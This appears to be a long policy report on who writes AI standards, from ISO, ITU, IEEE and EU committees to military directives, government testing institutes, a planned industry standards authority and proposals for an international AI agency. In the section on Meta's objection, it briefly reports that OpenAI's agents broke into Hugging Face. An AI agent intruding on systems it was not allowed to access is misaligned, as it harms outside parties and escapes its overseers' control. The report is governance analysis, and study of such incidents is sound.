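National bodies' dues pay for most of the work of the Geneva offices, according to the copy of the directives published by Metanorma, a tool for writing standards. Employers usually pay for the experts' time and travel, which favours companies large enough to spare an engineer for three years.

| Body | Who pays | Who attends | Who decides | How its texts become compulsory |
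|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National bodies, sales of standards, experts' employers | Experts named by national bodies; liaison organisations | National bodies, one vote each | Laws and contracts cite them; trade rules favour them |
| ITU | Member states, fees from companies | Officials, companies, universities | Members by agreement, with governments in control of policy matters | National telecoms rules and public tenders |
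| IEEE | Membership fees, sales, participants' employers | Individual engineers or companies | A voting group of individuals or of companies | Contracts and laws cite them |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies, sales, EU grants | Experts named by national bodies; consumer, union and business groups | National bodies, with more weight for large countries | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |
| NIST | The US government | Its own staff; the public comments | NIST | Federal rules, state laws and government contracts |

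The ITU lets each member state choose how much it contributes. A company pays roughly 32,000 Swiss francs a year to join the ITU's standards sector and can then propose and help write texts. Most technical texts pass through a quick procedure unless members object. For texts with regulatory or policy implications, the ITU can use a slower procedure that lets a single government at the meeting block approval.

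The IEEE reserves no seats for governments. A draft passes if at least 75 per cent of its voting group return ballots and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes are in favour. In 2021 the IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard that defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The IEEE is based in the United States and has to obey American law. In May 2019, after Washington restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, the IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing its papers. It lifted the ban within days, but Chinese participants had learned that American export rules could restrict their participation in the IEEE.

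The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no vote in ISO, where ANSI represents the United States, but its staff join working groups. They also write guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The framework is voluntary, but a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies that follow it a possible defence against some claims. Federal agencies must use NIST's cryptography standards, so companies that sell to those agencies have to meet them too. NIST can work faster than SC 42 because it needs no ballot, but it answers to the White House. In July 2025, President Trump's AI action plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

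### The late European standards

The European Union has the most direct way to turn a private standard into law. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that meet the requirements of an EU law. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. When the committee finishes a text, Commission officials check it against the law and, if satisfied, cite it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so regulators treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Other companies may comply in their own way but must prove that their approach meets the law's requirements.

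The Commission first asked for the AI Act standards in May 2023. In February 2025 its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the standards' delay on the complexity of the subject, limited resources, and the time an unusually large committee needed to agree. The act also contained requirements that no existing international standard covered.

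In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. They asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote after a successful public consultation and first ballot. If a draft skips that vote, the committee will deal with comments from the consultation only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

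ISO also permits skipping the final ballot when a draft needs no technical changes, but the European measure postpones technical changes until after publication. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The faster procedure came too late for the law's original timetable. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset*. The introduction to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards, which a private committee was writing, as one reason for the delay, alongside delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

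JTC 21 has since completed the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so companies can now rely on it for Article 17. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, because the new standard shows how their existing system relates to the act's duties. The other standards should arrive by early 2027, according to WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026). Even without further delay, companies with stand-alone systems would have less than a year to apply them.

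### Who sits in the European committee

CEN and CENELEC also have to make choices that are not purely technical when they write the European standards, such as how designers should protect fundamental rights, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out. She opened the inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work.

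Sources disagree about JTC 21's membership. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that joined the work through Britain's national body in March 2026, says those at the meetings are overwhelmingly company representatives, with civil society barely present.

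Both descriptions could be accurate. The Commission's figure comes from a questionnaire, not an official register, and "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. A small group of well-funded companies can also send more people to each meeting than a university can. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the committee's online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also requires participants to get consent before revealing who else took part when they use information from outside the official minutes.

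The Commission reasonably argues that industry needs a large presence because translating a law into specifications takes people who build the systems. To balance that presence somewhat, the EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition and €366,000 to the trade unions' confederation for their work on all kinds of standards. Small Business Standards, which receives €1.65 million, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. ANEC's experts contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. These groups can influence a standard's text, but national bodies vote on it.

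The public can read very little of the work while it is under way. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that an "overriding public interest" justified free access to harmonised standards, even though private organisations hold the copyright, Euronews (2024) reports. The ruling also put the organisations' income from sales in doubt. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. By then, the main choices have already been made. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

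### National influence

Nationality is a poor measure of influence on standards. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, with an American secretariat and a chair, Wael Diab, who worked for Huawei. Diab still chairs the committee. Under the directives, a chair may not represent a country and has no vote, but judges when members have reached consensus.

The best-known dispute over Chinese influence took place at the ITU. In December 2019, leaked documents showed that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and employers' checks on attendance. Human rights groups objected that engineers were making choices that belonged to legislators. They also feared that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, which often adopt ITU texts as national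 policy, would treat the standards as approval of the technology.

Supporters could answer that the texts were voluntary and that any member could have objected. Few Western technology companies were there to object, since they prefer to work in ISO, the IEEE and industry groups. But the number of Chinese proposals is a poor measure of their effects. Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems abroad before the dispute, and price and export loans probably mattered more to buyers than an ITU standard. China's proposals also don't always succeed. Huawei's plan for a new internet protocol stalled at the ITU in 2020 after European and American opposition.

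American influence comes largely through companies and secretariats, while Europe's comes from its many national votes and from a market where foreign companies must meet EU requirements. The European Commission also takes part in SC 42 as a liaison organisation, as do the ITU, the IEEE, UNESCO and Consumers International. Liaison organisations can comment and propose new standards but cannot vote.

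Developing countries have formal rights that many lack the resources to use. As full ISO members they can vote on final drafts, but by then the working groups have made most of the decisions. A participating member that misses two meetings in a row and names no experts can lose its status, a rule that is hardest on national bodies with few staff. The ITU is more attractive to many of these governments because their telecommunications officials already attend its meetings.

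Since 2025, ISO, IEC and the ITU have tried to coordinate their work on AI. The UN's Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024, encouraged this. In July 2025 the three organisations launched a shared database of AI standards, which helps small countries find out what exists before they send anyone to a meeting. At a summit in Seoul that December, they promised to pay more attention to human rights and to help developing countries take part. They did not merge their committees or change their voting rules, so a company that fails to persuade one body can still take its case to another.

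### How aviation and food standards gained force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, has made its technical standards close to compulsory. Its Council, a smaller group of elected states, adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all members object. A government that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. A state that does nothing is therefore bound by the standard, whereas a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it.

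ICAO's standards cover civil aircraft but not military ones. They work through mutual recognition, which means members must accept each other's licences and certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Airlines can then fly abroad without having each pilot and aircraft inspected again in every country.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited the national authorities that supervise airlines. Its auditors examine laws, inspectors' training and how the authorities issue licences. ICAO cannot fine a government that fails, but other countries can restrict that government's airlines. In 2015 auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority, and ICAO lifted its public warning in October 2017. The United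 States did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

An AI auditor would lack this kind of support in most countries, because most AI services don't need permission to reach foreign customers the way an airline needs permission to land. The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closest to a landing permit, since they let regulators keep a product off the market.

Food standards gained their force from trade law instead. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in 1963, writes voluntary rules on matters such as additives and pesticide residues. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety that took effect in 1995, a country whose rules conform to Codex is presumed to comply. A country that wants stricter rules needs a scientific justification, and an exporter's government can challenge those rules.

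The change made votes in Codex far more contentious. In July 1995 its members approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The EU banned beef produced with these hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. Judges ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway, so in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada to do the same on a smaller scale. In 2012, Codex members approved limits for another drug, ractopamine, by 69 votes to 67.

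Most AI standards would fall under a different WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade. It requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. It does not list the bodies that count as international. In 2002, Peru used this agreement and a Codex standard to win a dispute with the EU over which fish could be called "sardines". The judges also held that an international standard can count even if it was adopted without consensus. A standard that SC 42 approved over several countries' objections could therefore matter in a trade dispute. If an exporter argued that the AI Act's rules should follow ISO/IEC 42001, the EU would probably answer that the standard was inappropriate for protecting people's rights. The Commission has already made that argument about Article 17.

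Such a case might never reach a final ruling. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and it now has no members. A government that loses at the first stage can leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless it has joined the temporary replacement that the EU, China and others set up in 2020, which the United States has not.

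## Can technical standards reach military systems and frontier models?

Civil standards get most of their authority from laws that refer to them, and the main AI laws exempt armed forces. Some laws cover frontier models, but companies release new models faster than a committee can write a test and vote on it. Armed forces and AI companies have therefore begun to write rules for their own systems.

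### Where the civil laws stop

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under Article 2(3), the exemption applies to any kind of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. The act's introduction gives two main reasons for the exemption: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

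The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a port has to meet the act's requirements. The act also covers police use of borrowed military software, even for a short time. But an army can adapt a civilian model for targeting and use it with no duties under the act. The developer may well keep the quality procedures it adopted for civilian customers, but no market regulator will check them on the military version.

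The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence in almost the same words, so the negotiators had little choice. The exemption for national security is weaker. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

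An army can still adopt civil standards voluntarily or require them in its contracts. Any organisation, including a defence ministry, can use ISO/IEC 42001.

### What armed forces use instead

NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, has more than a thousand standardisation agreements. Experts from the member states draft each agreement, and each government decides whether to apply it, with or without reservations. The agreements mainly let one ally's equipment work with another's. STANAG 4586, for example, sets five levels of shared control over drones. At the lowest, an ally receives a drone's pictures second-hand, and at the highest it can launch, fly and land another country's drone. The agreement covers which ground station commands a drone, but not which decisions the drone may make without an operator.

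NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 sets out six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Governability is the easiest to test, because it requires people to be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In February 2023 a NATO board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish that year. The revised strategy of July 2024 still listed alliance-wide testing among its aims. NATO has been much faster at buying AI than at certifying it. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System about six months after setting out its requirements.

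National rules are more specific. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024.

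National rules are weak because the ministry that wants a weapon also tests it. The Pentagon has a separate office to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half. A government can also waive or rewrite its own directive without anyone else's approval.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives legal reviews of new weapons a basis in treaty law for the many states that have joined the protocol. Sweden and the United States began such reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The article leaves the method to each state, and only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to review weapons regularly.

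The lawyers usually start with specific bans, such as the one on blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Test firings show how far artillery shells land from the aiming point, but for an autonomous weapon the lawyers also need test records of the software's mistakes. They can approve the weapon with conditions, such as use only at sea, but the commander must still judge each attack.

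It is unclear how far Article 36 applies to software like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The article covers any new "means or method of warfare", and a government could argue that such software does or does not qualify. If it decides that a targeting program is only an office tool, an army can use the program without a legal review.

### Can engineers test for human judgement?

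Delegates at the CCW argued for months over "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and the words they finally chose are no more precise. An engineer could still test part of what that wording means. In a hypothetical example, an army has drones that search for self-propelled howitzers (artillery guns on tracks). An officer approves a search for only that type of target, within a radius of 5 kilometres and for no more than 30 minutes.

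The limit on area is the easiest to test. Engineers would fly the drone repeatedly while jamming its navigation and count how often it leaves the circle. If it never left in 300 flights, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such flights, most of which they would probably have to simulate.

The time limit matters because information about civilians goes out of date. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour, which is twice the width of the circle. Even if the officer saw no traffic inside the circle at launch, a bus could enter it before the mission ends. If the officer has also checked a belt 4 kilometres wide around the circle, a bus outside the belt would need at least six minutes to reach the circle at that speed. A standard could therefore tie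 the time limit to the area under observation, and a test could check that the drone stops searching when the time is up.

The limit on target type depends on context most of all. The table shows the expected results if the software examines every vehicle in the circle, recognises 95 per cent of howitzers and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a howitzer.

| Place | Howitzers | Civilian vehicles | Howitzers recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for howitzers | Share of identifications that are wrong |
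|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Edge of a town | 2 | 5,000 | 1.9 | 5 | 72% |

The software is the same in both places, but near the town most of the vehicles it picked out would be civilian. Suppose a government allows at most one mistake per 100 correct identifications. With *h* howitzers and *c* civilian vehicles, the rule is *c*/1,000 ≤ 0.95*h*/100, or *c* ≤ 9.5*h*. The officer could use the drones only where there are at most 9.5 civilian vehicles for each howitzer. This rule makes "context-appropriate" fairly exact, though it depends on the officer's estimate of the traffic.

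It also depends on an error rate that may not hold in combat. Snow, smoke or a decoy could raise the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 50. Errors may also come in groups, for example if the software misreads every vehicle of one model. A standard would have to specify the weather, backgrounds and decoys in the test, as well as the pass mark.

Engineers could test human judgement too. They might show an operator 200 proposed targets, 20 of them deliberately wrong, at the pace expected in battle. An operator who rejects 12 of the 20 has stopped 60 per cent of the errors. This tests the person, the screen and the time available together, and it would expose an arrangement in which the operator approves targets without assessing them.

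Some parts of the law do not fit any such test. An officer must judge whether destroying one howitzer justifies the risk to a family nearby, and no measurement can settle that. Engineers also cannot choose the pass mark, because that means deciding how many mistakes are tolerable. Governments could agree on a shared test method and each set their own limits. Russia wants every state to choose its own forms of control, so it might accept this more readily than a common limit, but it has accepted no test so far.

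Among civil standards bodies, the IEEE has come closest to writing standards for autonomous weapons. Its draft guidelines *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2016, included a chapter calling for meaningful human control of weapons and for records that make people accountable. In 2024 an IEEE research group published a framework for human decisions at each stage of a military AI system's life. It is a report, not a standard, so nobody can certify a weapon against it. IEEE 7009 is a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous machines in general. A weapons programme could use it to plan shutdown tests, but would have to set its own rules on targets.

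### The network of government institutes

Governments have tried to agree on how to test frontier models before agreeing on what to require of them. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China and India were not among the founders. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

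The members' joint tests have mainly examined testing methods. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. In the second, several institutes tested two models in ten languages and found the safeguards slightly weaker outside English. In the third, published in July 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, hacking ability and leaks of sensitive data.

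Such details can change the results a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task on 10 per cent of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while one that allows ten will report 65 per cent, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Both have tested properly, but they could not apply a treaty limit of 50 per cent consistently until they agreed on the number of attempts.

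The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require a company to hand over a model. The American and British institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine their developers under the AI Act. But those powers come from EU law, and the Commission cannot transfer them to other countries such as Japan or Kenya.

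Some institutes are also short of money and staff. Industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine ever more complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### The companies' own standards body

Three companies plan to fill part of the gap with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea goes back to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, written in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American body that would test the most capable models before release. He would use a set of benchmarks to define which models count as frontier models. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before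 its developer could deploy it in the United States.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter, whereas an ISO standard typically takes three years to develop. He also wants the body to develop secret tests, so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. If the danger becomes serious enough, he wants it to coordinate a slowdown.

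His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's power comes from a law that requires nearly every firm selling securities to the public to join, so an expelled firm loses most of its business.

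Other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, liked the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House soon began reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first, and they went ahead without a government supervisor.

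Most of what is public about the authority comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself, alongside CAISI.

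Nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a company could leave and keep selling its models. Customers, insurers or investors might insist on membership, which would give the authority some power, but there is no sign yet that they will.

The companies' own statements describe the authority only as a plan, though some reports treat it as already launched. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 15 September, it said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). On 24 September, The Information's sources said the launch was hoped for at the end of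 2026 or in early 2027. On 30 November, when Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's leaders all called for limits on AI, *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reported no launch. As of early December 2026, it is safest to treat the authority as a project with a working group and a provisional name.

A separate voluntary scheme may create a need for the authority's standards before the authority exists. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on controlling their own AI systems. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will probably choose auditors before the authority can set the qualifications for them.

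### Meta's objection and the fear of a cartel

Meta signed that accord but rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe. The two positions are compatible because the accord mainly concerns controls inside each company. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the authority's first round of evaluations, but the authority's benchmarks could bring them in later.

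Zuckerberg is right that an authority run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could impose costs on their competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about the laws that Amodei wants, saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that such rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

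Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers much of this complaint as long as the threshold stays high. But the authority would set the threshold, and its founders would benefit if that threshold covered a rival's model just before release.

Meta's alternative has a more serious problem, because one company's mistake can harm another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's safety rules. Leaving safety to each company gives outsiders no protection beyond the courts and legally required disclosure.

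The cartel accusation also has a legal side. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, which is what a coordinated slowdown would be. In 1975 the Supreme Court protected the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions from a competition lawsuit because the SEC supervised them. An authority with no government supervisor would have a much weaker defence. Amodei has suggested limited exemptions from competition law for work on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

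### Access and speed against independence

The companies' main advantage is that they can give testers unreleased models, engineers and computing power without a new law. They could also revise a test within weeks of an incident, which a committee that needs national ballots cannot do.

But the companies can withdraw that access as easily as they grant it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose tying companies to multi-year commitments of money and access, including access to models they use only internally. They also compare evaluators who depend on industry money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but the three authors warn that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

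They propose that industry pay for shared testing tools, research institutions such as RAND carry out the evaluations, and funders outside the industry pay for the work of defining "safe". This is better than a single body that writes the rules, runs the tests and depends on the companies it tests, though it is harder to fund. Governments are the obvious source of neutral money, but the companies are planning their own body because the American government held back.

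Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, because models change between tests and benchmarks soon become too easy. They would certify a company's testing and monitoring procedures instead. That is sensible for now, but like ISO/IEC 42001, it wouldn't show how dangerous a particular model is.

The authority's founders do not claim that it could replace a regulator. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", Ya Libnan reports. OpenAI also describes industry standards as an addition to mandatory rules.

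Even a mandatory version of Hassabis's test would do little about military AI. It would apply to models for the American market, and he does not say whether that includes models a company supplies directly to the Pentagon. The test would also measure the wrong things for a targeting system, since a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

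The other large gap is foreign participation. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country and hopes they will lead to international standards. But a Chinese company that does not sell in the United States could ignore the tests. American allies also want a say. Stan reports that on 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body, and would reserve seats on it for them.

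Giving countries seats on a standards body would not settle who gets to see the tests. Keeping a test secret is the best protection against companies training their models to pass it, but the test becomes less reliable as more people learn its contents. Britain or Japan might accept an American result on trust, or send a few cleared experts to check it. China has little reason to accept the result of a test its own engineers cannot see.

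## Is a new international AI agency needed, or a network of existing bodies?

No institution can make both an American and a Chinese developer open an unreleased frontier model to foreign testers. The companies' planned standards authority would depend on its members' goodwill, and the European Commission's powers apply only to the EU market. Some governments, researchers and executives think only a new international organisation could fill this gap. Others expect existing bodies to share the work.

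### An inspectorate, a certifier and a network

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a post from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, over every AI project above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules the agency might later set, and individual countries would then enforce them. The founders wanted the agency to deal only with catastrophic dangers and to leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to national governments. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the comparison to the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

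The argument for an inspectorate is that nobody will slow down without evidence that rivals are slowing down too. Some governments now agree in principle. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Türkiye and 16 other countries said UN members should "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Their statement is probably the one that Stan attributed to 21 countries and the EU. The signatories committed to very little by saying "explore", and President Trump rejected global control of AI on the same day.

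A certification scheme would need less access. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would examine countries instead of companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, and each would supervise its own developers. The organisation's auditors would check whether each national regulator met those standards, much as ICAO checks aviation authorities. If a country failed the audit, the others would refuse to import goods that relied on its AI, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips.

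Under this scheme each country's own officials would do the intrusive work, and foreigners would see only how those officials operate. The threat to trade would also give reluctant governments a reason to join. The Financial Action Task Force, another of the paper's models, has used similar pressure without a treaty. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks in those countries then find foreign business slower and more expensive. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022. To get off it, the government tightened its laws and prosecuted people who financed terrorism.

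But the penalty is hardest to use against the countries that matter most for AI, because few governments could afford to stop importing everything that American or Chinese companies make using AI. The United States also has no federal regulator that licenses frontier models, so the auditors would have very little to certify there.

The Carnegie Endowment's regime complex is partly a forecast and partly a design. Some bodies would include every state, some only like-minded governments, and others would also bring in companies and campaign groups. A few functions may need new institutions, but more often governments would extend the mandates of existing ones. One reason to expect several bodies rather than one is that the large powers already disagree about how to govern digital technology. On the internet, the United States left most decisions to the market, the EU protected individual rights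 and China kept the state in control. A single rule-making body would have to choose between these approaches or write rules vague enough to fit all three.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, Karadeglija reports. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its members, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agree on standards, review one another's progress and list the banks whose collapse would endanger the world economy. National regulators then make those banks hold more capital. A similar board for AI might list the developers with the most dangerous models and leave each government to impose the agreed tests on its own companies. Such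 a board would be much quicker to set up than an inspectorate. However, when reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was leading the international effort, he pointed to its domestic legislation.

### What a single body would gain and lose

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central body is more efficient and has more political power than a scattered set of small ones. For poor countries, that efficiency could determine whether they take part at all. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are absent from the major discussions of AI governance. A small foreign ministry might be able to follow one organisation, but not the ITU,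 SC 42, the REAIM summits and the network of government institutes as well.

But a central institution can be slow and brittle. Governments need years to negotiate a founding treaty and may be unable to amend it when the technology changes. A single failure also does more damage when no other body can take over, as WTO members discovered when the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The REAIM summits seem to have faced this trade-off in 2026, when a more specific text won far fewer endorsements.

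Having several bodies also lets governments choose the one that suits them. A state can use this choice to avoid strict rules, but supporters of the landmine ban used it to get around a deadlock. Separate bodies can sometimes coordinate without anyone in charge, as ISO, IEC and the ITU have begun to do. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help if it dealt with a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation.

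Drones, nuclear command and frontier models need different experts, so AI arms control as a whole is not a coherent set of issues. The case for one central body is much stronger for frontier models alone, because only a few companies build them, most of those companies are in two countries, and the same tests could apply to all the models.

### What the UN chose

Guterres backed the idea of an international AI agency in 2023, but the 39 experts he appointed that year did not recommend one. *Governing AI for Humanity*, their final report (September 2024), proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the Secretariat, along with measures on standards, training, funding and data. The experts thought governments might one day need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That condition is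 hard to apply because governments disagree about how serious the risks already are.

World leaders included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact that same month. The UN General Assembly did not settle the terms until 26 August 2025, when it adopted them without a vote. The United States therefore let the panel be created, although it voted against the list of members six months later.

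The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets modest terms for the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Two are American and two are Chinese. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. The Secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources while the UN is short of cash, though states and private donors may contribute if they do so publicly. The Assembly can reconsider both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the first panel members finish their three-year terms.

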